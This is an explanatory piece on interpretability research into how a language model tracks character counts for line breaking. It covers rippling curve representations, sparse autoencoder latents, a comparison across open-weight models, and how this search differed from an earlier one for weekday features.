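This account suggested a way to make the model miscount. Some heads that normally attend to the previous newline also attend to @@, which marks the start of a section in records of code changes. When the researchers inserted @@ into the aluminum example without changing the length of the line, the heads attended to it and the model stopped favouring a line break. They also tried 180 other character pairs in the same places. Most had a moderate effect and usually left the line break as the top prediction. The pairs that disrupted the prediction most were mainly ones used in code, and many of them also drew the heads' attention away.

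### Why the curve ripples

A curve in six dimensions is a compromise between giving each count its own direction and placing all the counts along a single ray. With 150 perpendicular directions, a model could tell every count apart, but the counts would take up 150 dimensions. On a single ray, the points would have to be far enough apart to survive noise, so the activation for 150 would have to be far longer than the one for 1. Transformers also rescale activations before each component uses them, which removes most differences in length. A bent curve can separate the counts while keeping their activations similar in length.

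Packing the curve into a few dimensions makes it ripple. Neighbouring counts have similar vectors, but as counts get further apart the similarity becomes negative and then positive again. Gurnee and colleagues call this "ringing". They found it in the averaged activations, the probes and the decoder vectors, so it is not just an effect of plotting a few principal components.

The waves that explain the order of the weekdays also explain the ringing. Suppose 150 positions lie around a circle, and each should resemble only its close neighbours. The table of similarities is circulant, so its patterns are waves, and a narrow peak of similarity requires many waves of roughly equal strength. With room for only five dimensions, the best approximation keeps the constant pattern and the first two pairs of waves. For two positions separated by an angle φ, the similarity is then about

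(1 + 2cos φ + 2cos 2φ)/5

This similarity is 1 for a position compared with itself and falls to zero for positions 30 apart. It reaches −0.25 at about 44 positions apart, then rises to 0.2 on the opposite side of the circle. These ripples remain because the waves that would have cancelled them were left out.

The researchers obtained similar ripples in a simulation. They placed 100 points on a sphere in six dimensions and made each point attract its six nearest neighbours on either side in the sequence and repel all the others. In three dimensions, the points settled into a shape like the seam of a baseball, which resembles the curves Modell and colleagues had plotted for colours, dates and years. Haiku's representations of row and column numbers in tables also have this shape.

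The simulation does not fully explain Haiku's curve. A boundary head has to slide the whole curve along itself with one linear map. This is possible for a curve made of waves, because the map can rotate each pair of waves by its own angle, but not for most rippled curves. Waves fitted to Haiku's curve explained at most 10 percentage points less variance than the same number of principal components, which explain the most variance possible. The fit is imperfect partly because the latents' ranges widen along the line.

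Gurnee and colleagues call the ripples optimal, which assumes that the model should make close counts similar and distant ones unrelated. Word embeddings have the same kind of bends without counting anything, so ripples alone do not show that a model needs precise counts. The similarity peaks also get narrower and the ripples get stronger from one early layer to the next. This is better evidence, since one would expect it if the model were refining its estimate.

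### Two descriptions and the complexity tax

Gurnee and colleagues regard the ten latents and the curve as two descriptions of the same object. You can read the count from which latents are active and how strongly, or from the position on the curve, where distance from the origin reflects the model's confidence. Either description is complete apart from reconstruction errors.

The description in terms of latents gives a person more to keep track of than the one in terms of curves. If ten latents encode the count and another ten encode the width, a boundary head involves 100 pairwise interactions, compared with one rotation of a curve. The researchers call this a "complexity tax". They still consider a correct description in terms of latents a real achievement, and it was the only one they had for the parts of the task that concern meaning, such as choosing the word "aluminum". Describing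 a curve took a lot of time and required a quantity they could measure. They present their work as "an existence proof more than a general recipe" and would like methods that find such shapes automatically.

A larger dictionary could divide the same manifold among more latents. Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, describe a regime in which this keeps happening, so that an SAE learns far fewer features than it has latents. Gurnee and colleagues did not see this with the character count. Their dictionaries of three different sizes divided the line into very similar ranges, though some latents had split according to line width.

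They call this way of dividing the curve canonical, and suggest that the start of the line gives every dictionary the same place to begin. If so, finding the same latents in several dictionaries does not establish that they are the model's basic units, because one continuous curve could produce the same agreement if it has a fixed end, which a ring lacks.

### The curve in open models

T-Tech's *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs* (2026) looked for the curve in open-weight models. The team wrapped 1,000 web documents at 150 characters and measured how often each model predicted the line breaks and how well a linear probe could recover the character count at the best layer.

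| Model | Line breaks predicted | Best layer | Probe R² | Variance in three components |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 77.9% | 11 | 0.868 | 93.9% |
| Qwen3-8B | 62.5% | 5 | 0.852 | 95.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | – | 5 | 0.791 | 97.1% |
| Pythia-410m | 63.8% | 6 | 0.724 | 97.4% |
| GPT-2 | 12.3–19.7% across sizes | 6 | 0.363 | 78.8% |

Models that do the task well have smooth curves with the counts in order, while GPT-2's curve is less regular. In published SAEs for Llama, Gemma and GPT-2, T-Tech also found latents that are active over limited stretches of the line. For Llama and Gemma, the directions of a few such latents were enough to reproduce most of the curve. Pythia-410m does the task far better than the larger GPT-2 XL, so size alone does not explain which models can do it. T-Tech suspects that the training text matters more.

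The best layers come later than in Haiku, and three components capture most of what took six there. One possible reason is that T-Tech used a single line width. When every line has room for 150 characters, the count also determines the space remaining, so these curves could represent either quantity or both. T-Tech did not change any activations, so its results confirm the curve's shape in other models but not the mechanism.

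### How the search differed from the one for weekdays

Engels and colleagues clustered a whole dictionary before they knew whether a model used the rings. Gurnee and colleagues instead started with a task the model does well and, without clustering, followed the latents that contributed to it. They therefore had evidence that the model used those latents before they saw a curve. However, this approach finds only features that matter to the chosen task, while the 2024 search could in principle find features on any subject.

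Clustering might have grouped the ten count latents, because neighbours on the curve have similar decoder vectors. But a person looking at the resulting plot would probably have overlooked it, because the tokens along it would be unrelated words that end at similar distances from the last line break, rather than a recognisable sequence like the days of the week. Gurnee and colleagues saw dozens of latents that seemed vaguely about newlines, and could not tell them apart by reading examples until they measured the latents' activity on text with known line widths. T-Tech likewise found that automatically written descriptions of the latents often missed their connection with position.

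The latents therefore gave Gurnee and colleagues what they call an "unsupervised entry point" to an investigation that soon relied on labels. Once the researchers knew that the model tracks characters since the last newline, they could display the curve using only averaging and PCA. T-Tech started with labelled positions and turned to SAEs at the end. A researcher could have guessed the right labels for weekdays from the start. In line-breaking, the model obviously had to count something, but the team needed the latents to learn which quantities it tracked and on which tokens.
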